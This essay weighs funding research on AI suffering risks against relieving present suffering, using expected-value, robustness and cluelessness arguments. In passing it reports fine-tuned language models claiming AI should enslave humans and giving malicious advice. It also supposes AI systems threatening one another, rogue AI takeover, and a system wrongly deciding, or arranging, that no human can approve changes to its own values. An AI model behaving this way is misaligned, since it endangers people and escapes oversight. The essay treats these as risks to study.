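# Whether work on AI suffering risks helps or backfires, compared with relieving suffering that can be measured now

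## What suffering risks are, and what it means not to know the sign of an intervention

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth so far. Most writing about s-risks concerns advanced artificial intelligence, because people can copy software easily and a capable AI system would have reason to keep its goals fixed. A harmful practice could therefore spread further and last longer than under any human institution. A few researchers and donors work to lower these risks. Others who care about suffering fund present relief, meaning work that reduces suffering now, particularly animal welfare reforms and pain relief for people. Nobody can observe whether work on suffering risks has lowered them, and some of that work might raise them.

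Definitions of suffering risk differ slightly. The LessWrong forum's entry *Risks of Astronomical Suffering* uses the absolute sense given above. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, uses a relative one, in which an event must cause suffering that is significant compared with all the future suffering that people can expect to influence. By this definition, a disaster larger than any in history might not count if the future held far more suffering from other sources. The paper also distinguishes suffering risks from risks of extinction or lost potential. An event that created 10^25 unhappy beings in a future with 10^35 happy ones would be a suffering risk in the paper's sense, though it would take little away from the good in that future. Neither definition mentions probability, so a risk can meet both and still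 be so unlikely that a donor has reason to ignore it.

### How AI could cause suffering on this scale

The literature describes four main routes:

- **Conflict and threats.** Powerful AI systems with opposed goals fail to reach a bargain, and one of them threatens or inflicts suffering as a tactic.
- **Malicious dispositions.** Training leaves an AI system with something like spite, sadism or a wish to punish.
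- **Misuse.** A cruel ruler or group uses AI to hurt others on a large scale and to stay in power.
- **Indifference.** An AI system, or a civilisation that relies on AI, creates vast numbers of artificial minds that suffer as a by-product of work or simulation.

The evidence for suffering risks from conflict is mostly theoretical. Althaus and Gloor point out that a party without compassion can extort a compassionate one by threatening to cause suffering, so suffering could result even if no party wants it for its own sake. Making each AI system obey its own user would not remove the danger, because the users' interests may diverge, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes.

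Jan Betley and colleagues, whose papers the Center on Long-Term Risk lists on its *Research* page, gave language models extra training on the narrow task of writing insecure code. Some of the models then claimed that AI should enslave humans and gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, with misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. This makes it more believable that a malicious disposition could arise by accident, though a model that writes hostile text is still far from one that wants to cause pain and has the means.

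The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* bases its argument about cruel people on studies in which sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism tend to occur together. It infers that people who want to cause suffering may be unusually inclined to seek power and unusually good at manipulating others. That is a reasonable guess, but a correlation between traits doesn't show whether such people end up in charge.

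Indifference has the clearest precedent. Farmers do not set out to make animals suffer, but as factory farming grew, the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion by 2020. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a hypothetical digital equivalent, in which trillions of artificial minds work under terrible conditions. The weak point of this scenario is its assumption that software can suffer, which philosophers dispute.

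The guide lists two general reasons to think all of this improbable: no direct evidence for such catastrophes exists, and most intelligent agents have goals other than increasing suffering. Althaus and Gloor reply that many separate routes lead to the same kind of outcome, so the chance that at least one occurs may be fairly high even if each is unlikely. The arithmetic is correct, but the total depends on how likely each route is. Ten routes with a chance of one in a billion each come to one in a hundred million at most.

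### Who works on the problem, and what the alternative looks like

The guide lists two organisations for people who want to donate. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London charity, says it studies malicious traits in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them. The Center for Reducing Suffering does research and outreach on suffering risks and on ethical views that give priority to reducing suffering.

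The Center on Long-Term Risk is a small charity. It asked donors for $400,000 to meet its target budget for 2026, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). It planned to hire one to three researchers for experiments with language models, one for conceptual work and one person to coordinate its community. This followed a year in which its executive director stepped down and his successor as head of research also left. By the middle of 2026 it had eight summer fellows, but a staff shortage was delaying its research on safe Pareto improvements, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026). These are changes in how parties bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The field has still grown since 2014, when the charity spent $28,422, according to its *Transparency* page.

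The Center for Reducing Suffering's *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) set a goal of $200,000, enough for the equivalent of three full-time staff. The organisation depends entirely on individual donors, and its yearly budget had been about $125,000 until then. Forethought, a research institute that studies AI-enabled coups among other subjects, asked for $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). That is more than six times the two smaller requests combined, although the sums cover different periods and none is a whole budget.

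People who favour work on AI suffering risks treat the field's small size as a reason to give, because if few people have looked, the best opportunities are probably still available. This assumes that the work does good. An extra $100,000 makes a visible difference to a field this small, whether the field is helping or doing harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that the work could do harm in a footnote to its fundraising request, which mentions the need to check whether interventions, including its own, "could make things worse".

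Relieving present suffering is easier to picture. A campaign might persuade a supermarket chain to stop selling eggs from caged hens, and an auditor can later visit the farms to see whether the hens are out of their cages. Or a hospice gives oral morphine to patients dying of cancer, and the next morning a nurse asks them how bad the pain is. The auditor and the nurse learn whether the direct effect happened, but not what shoppers ate instead of the eggs or what either change will lead to in fifty years.

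### Expected value and sign

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, with each result weighted by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of sparing fifty people a day of severe pain has the same expected value as sparing five people for certain. The sign of an intervention is whether its total effect is good (positive) or bad (negative), regardless of the size of that effect.

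Suppose a catastrophe would contain an amount of suffering S, and its probability is p if a donor does nothing. A grant for research lowers that probability by a, through the effect the donor intends. It also raises it by b, through backfire, which is any effect that works against the grant's own aim. Expected suffering goes from p × S to (p − a + b) × S, and the value of the grant is the expected suffering it prevents:

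value = (a − b) × S

The original probability p drops out. What remains is a difference between two small numbers, multiplied by a large one.

Suppose S is a trillion days of severe pain and a is 2 in a million. If b is 1 in a million, the grant prevents 1 in a million × 1 trillion, or one million, days of pain in expectation. If b is 3 in a million, it causes one million days in expectation. If the catastrophe were a thousand times worse, the grant would prevent a billion days in the first case and cause a billion in the second, but neither case would become more likely. Higher stakes make the expected effect larger, but its sign depends only on whether a is larger than b.

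No one can measure a or b to within a few parts in a million. Epidemiologists detect small changes in disease risk by comparing very large groups of people, but there is only one future to observe.

Large stakes do matter once a donor puts odds on the two possibilities. Say the donor is 51 per cent confident that b is 1 in a million and 49 per cent confident that it is 3 in a million. The expected value of the research grant is then 0.51 × 1 million − 0.49 × 1 million, or 20,000 days of pain prevented. If the same money would buy 5,000 days of relief through a hospice, the grant is four times as good in expectation. At 50 per cent confidence its expected value is zero, and at 49 per cent it does harm in expectation. The grant beats the hospice only if the donor's confidence is above 50.25 per cent.

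A donor can be very unsure whether a grant will help and still have a positive expected value to act on. Sign uncertainty is worse, because the donor doesn't know whether the expected effect is positive or negative. They have no good reason to put the chance of the grant helping at 51 per cent rather than 49. Unawareness means not having thought of some possible consequences, or understanding them only in rough outline. It makes sign uncertainty more common, since nobody can estimate the probability of a way of backfiring that no one has thought of.

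The formula also assumes that the intended effect and the backfire involve catastrophes of the same size. If the grant instead makes one catastrophe less likely and another, three times as bad, more likely, then with a = 2 in a million and b = 1 in a million the result is (2 − 3) in a million × S, a loss instead of a gain. The sign can therefore depend on how bad the outcomes are relative to each other, though scaling them all up by the same factor doesn't change it.

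### Outcome robustness and implementation robustness

A donor who wants to know whether a grant is net-positive has to look for what could make it net-negative. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (November 2025) sorts these possibilities into two kinds, using a framework he credits to Anni Leskelä. DiGiovanni, who leads the Center on Long-Term Risk's work on safe Pareto improvements, calls an intervention robust to the extent that the argument that it is net-positive doesn't depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, including undiscovered ones.

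Most interventions aim to change a target variable, some broad feature of the world such as the chance that AI systems take control from humans. The total effect of an intervention is v × Δx + r, where Δx is the change in the target variable, v is the value of each unit of change, and r is the value of everything else the intervention alters. Outcome robustness is confidence about the sign of v, meaning that moving the variable in the intended direction would be good even after allowing for deep uncertainty. Implementation robustness is confidence about the sign of Δx, meaning that the intervention would move the variable that way, and confidence that r is not negative enough to outweigh the gain.

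DiGiovanni's figure shows four cases. In the favourable case, we know how the value of the future varies with the target variable and can change only that variable, as intended, so acting is robustly better than doing nothing.

In another case, an intervention changes the variable as planned, but the change itself may lower total value. His example is trying to ensure that humans, rather than misaligned AI systems, settle space. He concludes that it is unclear which is better, because "human" and "misaligned AI" are coarse categories that could differ systematically in many ways. The comparison becomes harder still once it includes dealings with alien civilisations, or acausal trade, a proposed form of cooperation between agents that cannot communicate.

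The remaining two cases are failures of implementation, and DiGiovanni illustrates both with AI safety work. Such work might make AI companies complacent and so raise the risk that AI disempowers humanity, which would move the target variable the wrong way. Or it might have a side effect on a variable it wasn't aimed at, by raising the risk of extinction from another cause, such as a war between great powers with new weapons of mass destruction. He gives no evidence that safety work has had either effect, and the examples only show what a donor would need to rule out. He warns that people often check for one kind of robustness and forget the other, or see that the target will move the right way and neglect the side effects.

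One proposal in the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide is to widen the circle of beings whose suffering people care about. A campaign could fully achieve this and still do harm, because a future civilisation that valued the lives of such beings might create far more of them, some in misery. An evaluator who surveyed public attitudes would still report a success. Measuring the target variable gives evidence about how much it changed (Δx) but not about the value of that change (v), and the same is true of counting hens outside cages.

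### The donor's choice

A donor who cares about suffering more than anything else could give a fixed sum to the Center on Long-Term Risk or the Center for Reducing Suffering. If their research works, it could prevent more suffering than almost any other gift, but the change in probability would be too small for anyone to detect, so the donor would have to judge whether a exceeds b without observing either. The donor could instead give the money to help hens and hospice patients. The guide itself acknowledges that there is more direct evidence about present suffering than about suffering risks. An auditor or a nurse can check the direct effects of this help, but its consequences for later generations of animals and people would be as hard to see as those of the research. The donor could also split the money or hold it until the evidence improves.

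## The case that work on AI suffering risks can be made reliably positive

Researchers who work on AI suffering risks accept that they will never observe the final effect of their work, but they think they can still give good reasons to expect it to help. A doctor who persuades a patient to stop smoking never finds out which illness the patient avoided, but she has good reason to expect her advice to help. Much of the case for work on suffering risks is an attempt to show that researchers can have similar grounds for their expectations.

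### A target that most moral views share

Some people want a future with as many happy lives as possible, while others care more about freedom or about people who are already alive. But hardly anyone would welcome a future in which vast numbers of beings suffer intensely. In *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, an essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Ajantaival (2025) argues that people who judge actions by their consequences, by duties or by virtues can all want to prevent disasters with many very badly off victims, even if their reasons differ.

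He compares the future to a lottery in which some tickets are terrible. Preventing extinction is like buying more tickets, and people can reasonably disagree about whether they want more. Reducing suffering risks raises the average value of the tickets humanity already holds. He writes that virtually every moral view can approve of that "if all else is equal". He limits the claim to efforts that do not reduce these risks by causing extinction.

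Ajantaival borrows the idea of a risk factor from medicine to turn agreement on what to avoid into guidance on what to do. Lack of exercise makes many diseases more likely, so a doctor can recommend exercise without knowing which disease a patient would otherwise get. His candidate risk factors for suffering risks include sadism or vengefulness among powerful people, fanaticism and escalating conflict, strong incentives to ignore harm, and moral concern that leaves out some kinds of being. Several of these also make extinction or present suffering worse, so people with different priorities could work on them together.

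He expects the factors to multiply one another. For example, polarisation and conflict make it easier for a cruel person to gain power, and advanced technology increases the damage that person can do. He would therefore rather keep every factor fairly low than focus entirely on eliminating one. He compares this to travellers avoiding dangerous peaks by keeping to low ground, even though they don't know where each peak is.

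All this supports outcome robustness. "Less suffering risk" is a much safer target than "humans rather than misaligned AI settle space", DiGiovanni's example of a failure. But nobody can reduce suffering risk directly. A campaigner has to work on a proxy, such as concern for animals or norms of cooperation, and then show that more of the proxy is good. The previous section gave a reason to doubt this for wider moral concern. Ajantaival lists "optimally inclusive moral concern" among his aims and refers readers elsewhere for the risks of expanding it. The word "optimally" hides a difficulty, because a campaigner has to know how inclusive moral concern should be.

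The condition that all else is equal also excludes the cases in which people with different moral views would disagree. Suppose a treaty made AI systems less likely to threaten one another but made human extinction slightly more likely. Someone who wants a large and happy future might reject the treaty, while someone who cares only about suffering might support it, even though both want to reduce such threats. Their agreement on that target is therefore not evidence of implementation robustness.

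The medical analogy is also weaker than it looks. Doctors know that smoking causes cancer because researchers followed large numbers of smokers and non-smokers. No one has a comparable sample of civilisations in which some ended in astronomical suffering. History does contain many smaller atrocities, from which we can fairly infer that cruel rulers and escalating wars are dangerous. There is much less evidence for a similar inference about factors with no such history, such as how people will regard artificial minds.

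Ajantaival admits that uncertainty about long-term effects can be vast, even paralysing, and that nobody agrees on the best proxies. One of his replies, taken from the writer Magnus Vinding, is that people often find good strategies in games, business and politics without being able to predict outcomes. A chess player can't foresee the final position and still knows to protect the king. But chess players learned this from many finished games, and a business with a bad strategy eventually runs out of money, whereas people working on suffering risks have no completed cases to learn from.

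His second reply requires less foresight. Some conditions, once established, could last for a very long time and make large-scale suffering more likely. People can try to avoid the ones they already foresee, and leave their successors more knowledge and resources to deal with the rest. This requires predicting the next few decades rather than the distant future, which is still hard, but people have made similar predictions before.

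The common-ground argument is most persuasive when the proxy is valuable for other reasons. Keeping sadists out of power would be good even if suffering risks turned out not to exist, so a donor who doubts the rest of the field could still fund it. Most research on AI bargaining lacks this second justification.

### Choosing work that is unlikely to backfire

Ajantaival also warns that if reducing suffering risks could be the best thing a person ever does, increasing them could be the worst, so people should avoid acting too early. The Center on Long-Term Risk tries to select its projects with this in mind. DiGiovanni gives the clearest account of this in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which sets out the charity's plans for promoting safe Pareto improvements in bargaining between AI systems.

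One of his precautions is to work on narrow mistakes, so his team would test current language models for failures that no expert would defend. Examples include recommending an irreversible commitment without considering a safer alternative, or giving a plainly wrong answer about what counts as a safe Pareto improvement. The team would share the examples it finds with safety teams at AI companies. He prefers this to changing how models bargain in general, because even a well-meant change of that kind could have "large and negative off-target effects". The reasoning is that correcting an error should help whichever theory of bargaining turns out to be right, while making a model tougher or softer helps only if one theory is right.

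Training a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour broadly, as Betley and colleagues found with insecure code. Anders Cairns Woodruff, whose work the Center on Long-Term Risk lists with its own, got a similar result from harmless data. He trained GPT-4.1 on statements of unpopular taste in areas such as music and architecture, after which an average of 15.9 per cent of its answers to the original test questions were misaligned. Neither experiment tested bargaining. DiGiovanni also suggests starting with a milder step, putting reading material about safe Pareto improvements in a model's prompt, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The risk of broad changes would arise if a company used his examples as training data.

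Another precaution is to keep options open. Suppose a developer forbids its AI system to change its own values without human approval, and a war between AI systems then kills everyone who could approve. The surviving system could not adopt a surrogate goal, an added goal that draws threats away from what its principal really values. DiGiovanni proposes a clause permitting this particular change when the system cannot possibly check with a human, and he thinks the clause would add very little risk of misalignment. But a system could wrongly conclude that no human can be reached, or make that true itself, so even this small addition needs its own backfire analysis.

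DiGiovanni also looks for measures that don't change the balance of power. An attempt to reduce conflict can fail if it makes one side demand more, so that bargaining breaks down more often, or demand less, so that others exploit it. The safe Pareto improvements he favours make a breakdown less harmful without changing any side's demands. He qualifies this with "all else equal", because parties who expect conflict to do less harm might demand more from the start.

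The agenda is modest in other ways too. DiGiovanni wants to persuade technical staff at AI companies to avoid closing off safe Pareto improvements where doing so takes little effort, and does not want to push for "expensive or far-reaching changes to AI training". He expects advanced AI systems to use these methods by default, though he does not think this is overwhelmingly likely. He is unsure how well evidence from today's models will apply to later ones.

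In the earlier formula, this kind of restraint lowers b, the backfire. It also lowers a, the intended effect, since a small request to an AI company can do only limited good. A positive net effect becomes more likely if b falls faster than a. That seems likely for side effects that come from breadth, such as a general change in how aggressively models negotiate. It is less clear for side effects that come from drawing companies' attention to the subject, because a short, inexpensive proposal might draw as much attention as a long one.

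### Deciding when to act

A measure that would help at one time may do harm at another. In its *2025 Plans*, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity, used the term "strategic readiness" for research on when and how interventions robustly reduce suffering risks. Researchers would begin with "nearcasting", which means asking how events would unfold if transformative AI arrived in a world much like today's. They would combine those forecasts with accounts of how a catastrophe could come about, write scenarios, and model what an intervention would do in each. From this they would identify the conditions under which to intervene.

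By the end of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk had applied the idea to its two programmes, on safe Pareto improvements and on the personas that language models acquire in training. For 2026, it planned to identify the conditions for safely putting each programme's results into practice, analyse how each might backfire, and watch for developments in the world that would indicate readiness.

The charity's plans for 2025 and 2026 do not name any of these developments, but the bargaining agenda suggests a possible example. DiGiovanni writes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment. If that is correct, news that companies were about to let AI agents make binding commitments that other parties could verify would be a reason to act quickly. If the charity acted well before then, it might recommend rules for a kind of commitment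 that nobody yet understands, and companies might keep those rules after they had stopped making sense. But if it waited until afterwards, it might be too late to use surrogate goals. A readiness test therefore has to guard against acting too late as well as too early.

The charity has already found ways its own work could go wrong, which is a good reason to keep looking for more. In its review of 2025, it said it had refined its understanding of when efforts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them, and warned that many intuitive approaches have unintended consequences. This should count in its favour with donors, because an organisation that only wanted to defend its programmes would have little reason to look for such cases or mention them.

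Much of this research is private. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, it has mainly supported the two programmes. The charity says on its research page that its persona and bargaining agendas cover most of its current work. DiGiovanni's short memo on outcome and implementation robustness summarises some earlier internal work, but it gives only definitions and brief examples and does not apply them to safe Pareto improvements or persona research. Readers can therefore learn which questions the charity asks, but not how it rated its own projects. The work also depends on very few people. The charity hoped to hire one conceptual researcher in 2026, who was meant to provide continuity in it.

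An observer could check whether a signal in the readiness criteria had occurred, at least if it was something like companies letting AI agents make binding commitments. But no later event will settle whether that was the right moment to act, because that is a claim about the probability of a catastrophe. Even if the charity saw its signal and several companies adopted its proposal, the charity might still not know whether conflict between AI systems had become less likely.

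Two weaker checks are possible. The charity could publish more of the reasoning behind its criteria, so that outsiders could examine it and might notice a way the work could backfire that a handful of colleagues had missed. It could also write down its signals in advance, together with what it would do or refrain from doing in response to each, and deposit the list with someone independent. A few years later, a reviewer could see whether the charity had kept to the list or departed from it once it had a proposal ready. That would test the charity's discipline, but not whether its rules were good.

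### Small improvements and very large stakes

Even if these precautions leave a donor with only a slight expectation that the research helps, that may be enough if the stakes are large. The best-known defence of this kind of reasoning is by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021). *The Case for Strong Longtermism* argues that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today.

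Their benchmark for doing good now is distributing bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they use estimates they consider cautious. They put the chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction at 0.1 per cent over the coming century, and they suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1 per cent of those catastrophes. That spending would lower the risk by one in 100,000, or by one in a trillion for each $100. The value of this reduction depends on how many future lives are at stake, for which they give three estimates.

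| Expected future lives | Value of $100 spent on AI risk, in lives saved | Share of the effect that must remain after backfire to match bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (main estimate) | 1 trillion | 1 part in 40 trillion |
| 10^18 (low estimate) | 1 million | 1 part in 40 million |
| 10^14 (restricted estimate) | 100 | 1 part in 4,000 |

The first two columns are from Greaves and MacAskill. The last column divides the bednet figure by the second column, which gives the share of the intended effect that must remain after backfire for the money to do as much good as bednets. Even on the restricted estimate, which leaves out space settlement and digital minds, backfire could cancel 99.9 per cent of the intended effect and the money would still do more good than bednets.

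These figures count lives saved, so a donor who cares mainly about suffering can't simply adopt them. Part of the argument still applies, though. Greaves and MacAskill point out that if an AI system or a dictator with AI took control, there would probably be a very large population afterwards, so work on AI could make those lives better or worse without affecting whether they exist. The argument would therefore hold even for someone who expects the future to be bad on balance. Their comparison with present relief is less helpful here, because they mention that campaigns against factory farming might be a better use of money than bednets but leave them aside to avoid comparing species. For a donor choosing between funding research and helping hens, the gap could be much smaller than the table suggests.

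Greaves and MacAskill answer the complaint that the numbers are arbitrary by asking what someone would have to believe for the conclusion to fail. If there are 10^14 future lives, the chance of catastrophe is 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion reduces that chance by 0.001 per cent, then $100 would save only 0.001 lives, fewer than it would save if spent on bednets. They think it unreasonable to hold all three beliefs at once. They are somewhat less sure when a donor has a range of probabilities instead of a single best guess, but still think that no reasonable range would include figures that low.

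Every number in that exchange is positive. The sceptic in their example thinks AI spending does a tiny amount of good, whereas a donor worried about backfire thinks it might do harm, and a larger S does not address that worry. On whether the effect is good or harmful, they say only that it would be "overly pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than counterproductivity". This is a sensible presumption in most of life, where people who try to do something usually bring it about more often than its opposite, but where they also learn from failure and drop the methods that don't work.

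By the same arithmetic, a donor whose confidence is just above the break-even point should fund the research ahead of almost anything else, while a donor just below it should do almost anything to stop the research. Both could have read the same papers. A defender can reply that every decision has to rest on a best guess, and that ignoring a slight lean either way is itself a choice. That reply is fair only if the lean reflects evidence rather than mood.

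Greaves and MacAskill also argue that a donor who finds no current project convincing could pay for research into which projects would help, or save the money until a good one appears. A critic would then have to be nearly certain that nothing useful exists and that nobody will ever find it to dismiss the far future altogether. This is the best defence of funding strategic readiness, since the purpose of that work is to find out when to act. This defence depends on the findings reaching people who will use them, which is harder when much of the work is private.

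Small donors face a further problem. If $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000, a $10,000 gift lowers it proportionally, by one in ten billion. Greaves and MacAskill concede that it is less clear that an individual should act on such a tiny probability than that a society should act on one in 100,000. They list this among the weakest points in their case, along with their cost-effectiveness figures and their treatment of cluelessness.

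### Who should do the technical work

Some people who want to reduce suffering risks doubt that the existing field is the right group to do the technical work. Its founders chose the problem because the outcome would be so terrible, not because they had the skills to prevent it. The most promising technical measures require detailed knowledge of how companies train advanced AI systems. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, are more likely to have that knowledge. One such measure would be to design a system's goals so that a small error could not turn them into the worst possible ones.

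On this argument, such measures could work because an AI agent pursues its goals in many circumstances, so anyone who shapes the goals of the first powerful systems has some influence over situations that no one can foresee. Researchers would not need a detailed forecast of the distant future, only a good understanding of the next generation of systems. It may still be too early for that, in which case alignment researchers would be the first to notice when the time had come, and so could do part of the monitoring that strategic readiness requires.

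Proponents of this argument also point out that someone who sets out to find the worst possible scenarios, and then looks for reasons they might happen, will tend to overrate both their probability and their severity. Specialists who came to the subject another way could correct for this, though they have their own biases, including a wish to believe that the work they already do is enough. Proponents accept that ordinary alignment work might raise some suffering risks while lowering others, and they want some alignment researchers to spend part of their time on suffering risks specifically. Some add that the net effect of ordinary alignment work on these risks is probably small because it is unclear whether the effect is good or bad, but uncertainty about the direction of an effect is not evidence that the effect is small.

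The Center on Long-Term Risk has largely accepted the practical point. It says its main priority in 2025 was to build expertise and relationships with AI companies, safety researchers and government AI safety institutes, because many promising technical measures would have to go through them. This has had some success. The charity reports that OpenAI and Anthropic followed up the research on emergent misalignment, and that Anthropic found that a training technique the charity had helped develop was effective against some of the same failures.

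Working through companies makes a good idea more likely to reach the systems that matter, but it gives the charity less control over how the idea is used. A company may adopt a technique because it makes a product more reliable, alter it to suit its own training methods, and apply it in ways the charity did not consider in its backfire analysis. A donor to the charity therefore also relies on the company's judgement.

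## The case that nobody can tell whether such work helps or harms

Choosing projects carefully only helps if someone can judge whether the good a project might do outweighs the harm. Some philosophers think nobody can make that judgement about research on suffering risks, however careful they are. They question what anyone can know about the total effects of any action, including giving out malaria nets or running hospices, and don't claim to have found a hidden danger in the research.

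### From Lenman to Mogensen

The philosopher James Lenman opened the modern debate in 2000. He argued that anyone who judges actions by their consequences has to count all of them, and that most lie in a future nobody can foresee. He concluded that people who aim only at good consequences have almost nothing to guide them. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) illustrates the problem with Johann Kühberger, a director of music at Passau cathedral, who told his successor that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, a brave and kind act led to millions of deaths. So did every earlier event that put Kühberger by the river, including his parents' decision to have a child when they did.

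An obvious reply is that expected value is meant for decisions whose outcomes are uncertain. In 2016 Hilary Greaves accepted this reply for some cases and rejected it for others. She called the first kind simple cluelessness. For example, someone who leaves home a minute late might delay a stranger and so change which child that stranger conceives, and the child might become a tyrant. But leaving on time could produce a tyrant in the same way, and nobody has reason to think either more likely. The two possibilities cancel out, so the person can decide based on the foreseeable effects.

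Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons to think the unforeseen effects of one option would tend to be better, other reasons to think they would tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves gives the example of malaria nets, and Mogensen fills in the details. Nets save children, which may enlarge the population. But parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer of them, and studies disagree about which effect is larger. A larger population might produce more inventions, or it might strain resources and drive other species to extinction. These considerations are not symmetrical, so nobody can simply assume they cancel out.

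Being unable to tell which of two options is better is different from judging them exactly equal. If they were exactly equal, adding a pound to one would settle the choice. But if someone has studied the arguments about pausing AI development and still can't say whether a pause would reduce risk, a few more signatures on an open letter in favour won't settle it for them.

Mogensen, who wrote the paper at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, asks how a reasonable person should decide in such a case. Using a single probability would imply more knowledge than the evidence supports, so he represents the person's beliefs by the whole set of probabilities that the evidence allows. Each of these gives an option an expected value, and the range of those values is the option's imprecise expected value. Under the maximality rule, which he thinks nobody can rule out, one option is better than another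 only if its expected value is higher under every probability in the set. If its expected value is higher under some and lower under others, the two options are incomparable, so neither is better and they are not equally good.

Suppose, as before, that a catastrophe would contain a trillion days of severe pain. If the evidence is consistent with the grant changing the net probability of catastrophe by anything from a fall of one in a million to a rise of one in a million, the grant's imprecise expected value ranges from a million days prevented to a million days caused. A hospice that relieves 5,000 days of pain, counting only its direct effect, is worse than the grant under the most optimistic estimate and better under the most pessimistic, so the rule doesn't rank them. A bigger catastrophe would widen the range in both directions, so the argument from large stakes doesn't help once the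 range includes zero.

The rule can sometimes rank two options whose ranges overlap, because it compares them under one estimate at a time. For example, if two grants were identical except that the second guaranteed an extra day of relief, the second would be better under every estimate.

Mogensen applies the rule to a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, could save a young child's life for about $4,500. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom has calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could be worth far more than a billion lives. Nets probably change that risk slightly, but nobody knows whether they raise or lower it. If even one admissible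 estimate favours the wishes, a person who cares only about doing the most good has no reason to prefer either the nets or the wishes.

He admits that he can't prove that a rational person's estimates must be so spread out, and he relies on intuition for this step, which is the weakest in the argument. A reader who thinks the evidence narrows the estimates enough to favour nets can accept the maximality rule and still reject the result.

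### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni argues that unawareness makes the estimates spread out, because people have pictured few of the possible consequences in any detail. He made the case in a series of essays in 2025. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restated it as three premises:

1. The normative premise is about justification. To justify preferring A to B on impartial grounds, counting everyone's welfare wherever and whenever they live, a person needs reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves would assign A the higher expected value. This idealised self could add up every consequence of both actions. A rule of thumb that favours A is not enough.
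2. The conceptual premise is about coarse understanding. If a person's picture of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no argument for expecting the idealised verdict to favour A, to favour B or to be a tie.
3. The empirical premise is that everyone's picture of the consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial altruistic grounds. People can still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion.

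His 2025 essay explains the source of this coarseness. A phrase like "misaligned AI takes over" covers both a future in which the AI fills space with paperclips and one in which it leaves humans 1 per cent of the reachable universe. Someone who gives the first scenario 80 per cent of the weight will value a takeover very differently from someone who gives it 20 per cent, and there is no evidence to show who is right. There are also possibilities nobody has thought of, and the ideas people do have are not a fair sample of them, since those ideas depend on personal interests, chance reading and the habits of a small community. People who like to act may think more readily of a project's advantages, and timid people of its dangers.

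People who reject the conclusion should therefore say which premise they reject, because the practical advice depends on it. Someone who denies the normative premise, and thinks it is enough to set aside the effects they are clueless about (a move called bracketing), should probably turn to present causes. Someone who thinks a best guess is always available should look for the projects that look best after weighing even very speculative considerations. Someone else might accept both the normative and the conceptual premise but believe that some cautious steps, such as saving money, avoid the problem.

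### How the sign flips in a model of AI safety work

The model that shows what these premises mean in practice comes from DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. It concerns AI control, a branch of AI safety that tries to prevent AI systems from doing serious damage even if their goals are bad. He supposes that the future will soon settle into one of four states: rule by rogue AI systems, by benevolent humans or by malevolent humans, and everything else. The last group includes wars that end humanity before it settles space. The value of the work is the sum, over the four futures, of the change it makes in the probability of each multiplied by how good that future would be:

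value = Δp(rogue) × v(rogue) + Δp(benevolent) × v(benevolent) + Δp(malevolent) × v(malevolent) + Δp(other) × v(other)

The four changes in probability add up to zero, because one future can become more likely only if others become less likely. DiGiovanni then gives a range for each quantity.

| Future | Change in its probability, in percentage points | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI systems | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
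| Benevolent humans | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent humans | whatever balances the rest | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Everything else | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

He admits that he made these numbers up, but claims that nobody has good reason to pick narrower ranges. He then chooses three sets of estimates from within the ranges and alters each slightly.

| Question | What he alters | Value before | Value after |
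|---|---|---|---|
| How good is rule by benevolent humans? | Its value falls from 2.0 to 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| Does the work make rogue AI less likely? | A fall of 0.5 points becomes a rise of 0.5 points | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| Which futures become likelier instead? | The gain for benevolent humans shrinks from 0.2 points to 0.04, and the rest goes to "everything else" | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

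The first row is a test of outcome robustness. Control work lowers the probability of rogue AI by 2 percentage points. It raises the probability of benevolent rule by 1 point, of malevolent rule by 0.1 and of all other futures by 0.9. The example assigns values of 0.7 to rogue AI, 2.0 to benevolent rule, −0.2 to malevolent rule and 0 to the other futures, so the work changes expected value by 0.01 × 2.0 − 0.02 × 0.7 − 0.001 × 0.2, or +0.0058. The change would be zero if benevolent rule were worth 1.42. In this example, benevolent human rule therefore has to be worth about twice as much as rogue AI for the work to help, because only half of the probability taken from rogue AI goes to benevolent humans.

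The other two rows test implementation robustness. In one, control work makes companies complacent, which raises the chance of rogue AI and lowers the chance of fairly good futures. In the other, the work reduces the chance of rogue AI exactly as planned, but most of that probability shifts to slightly bad futures.

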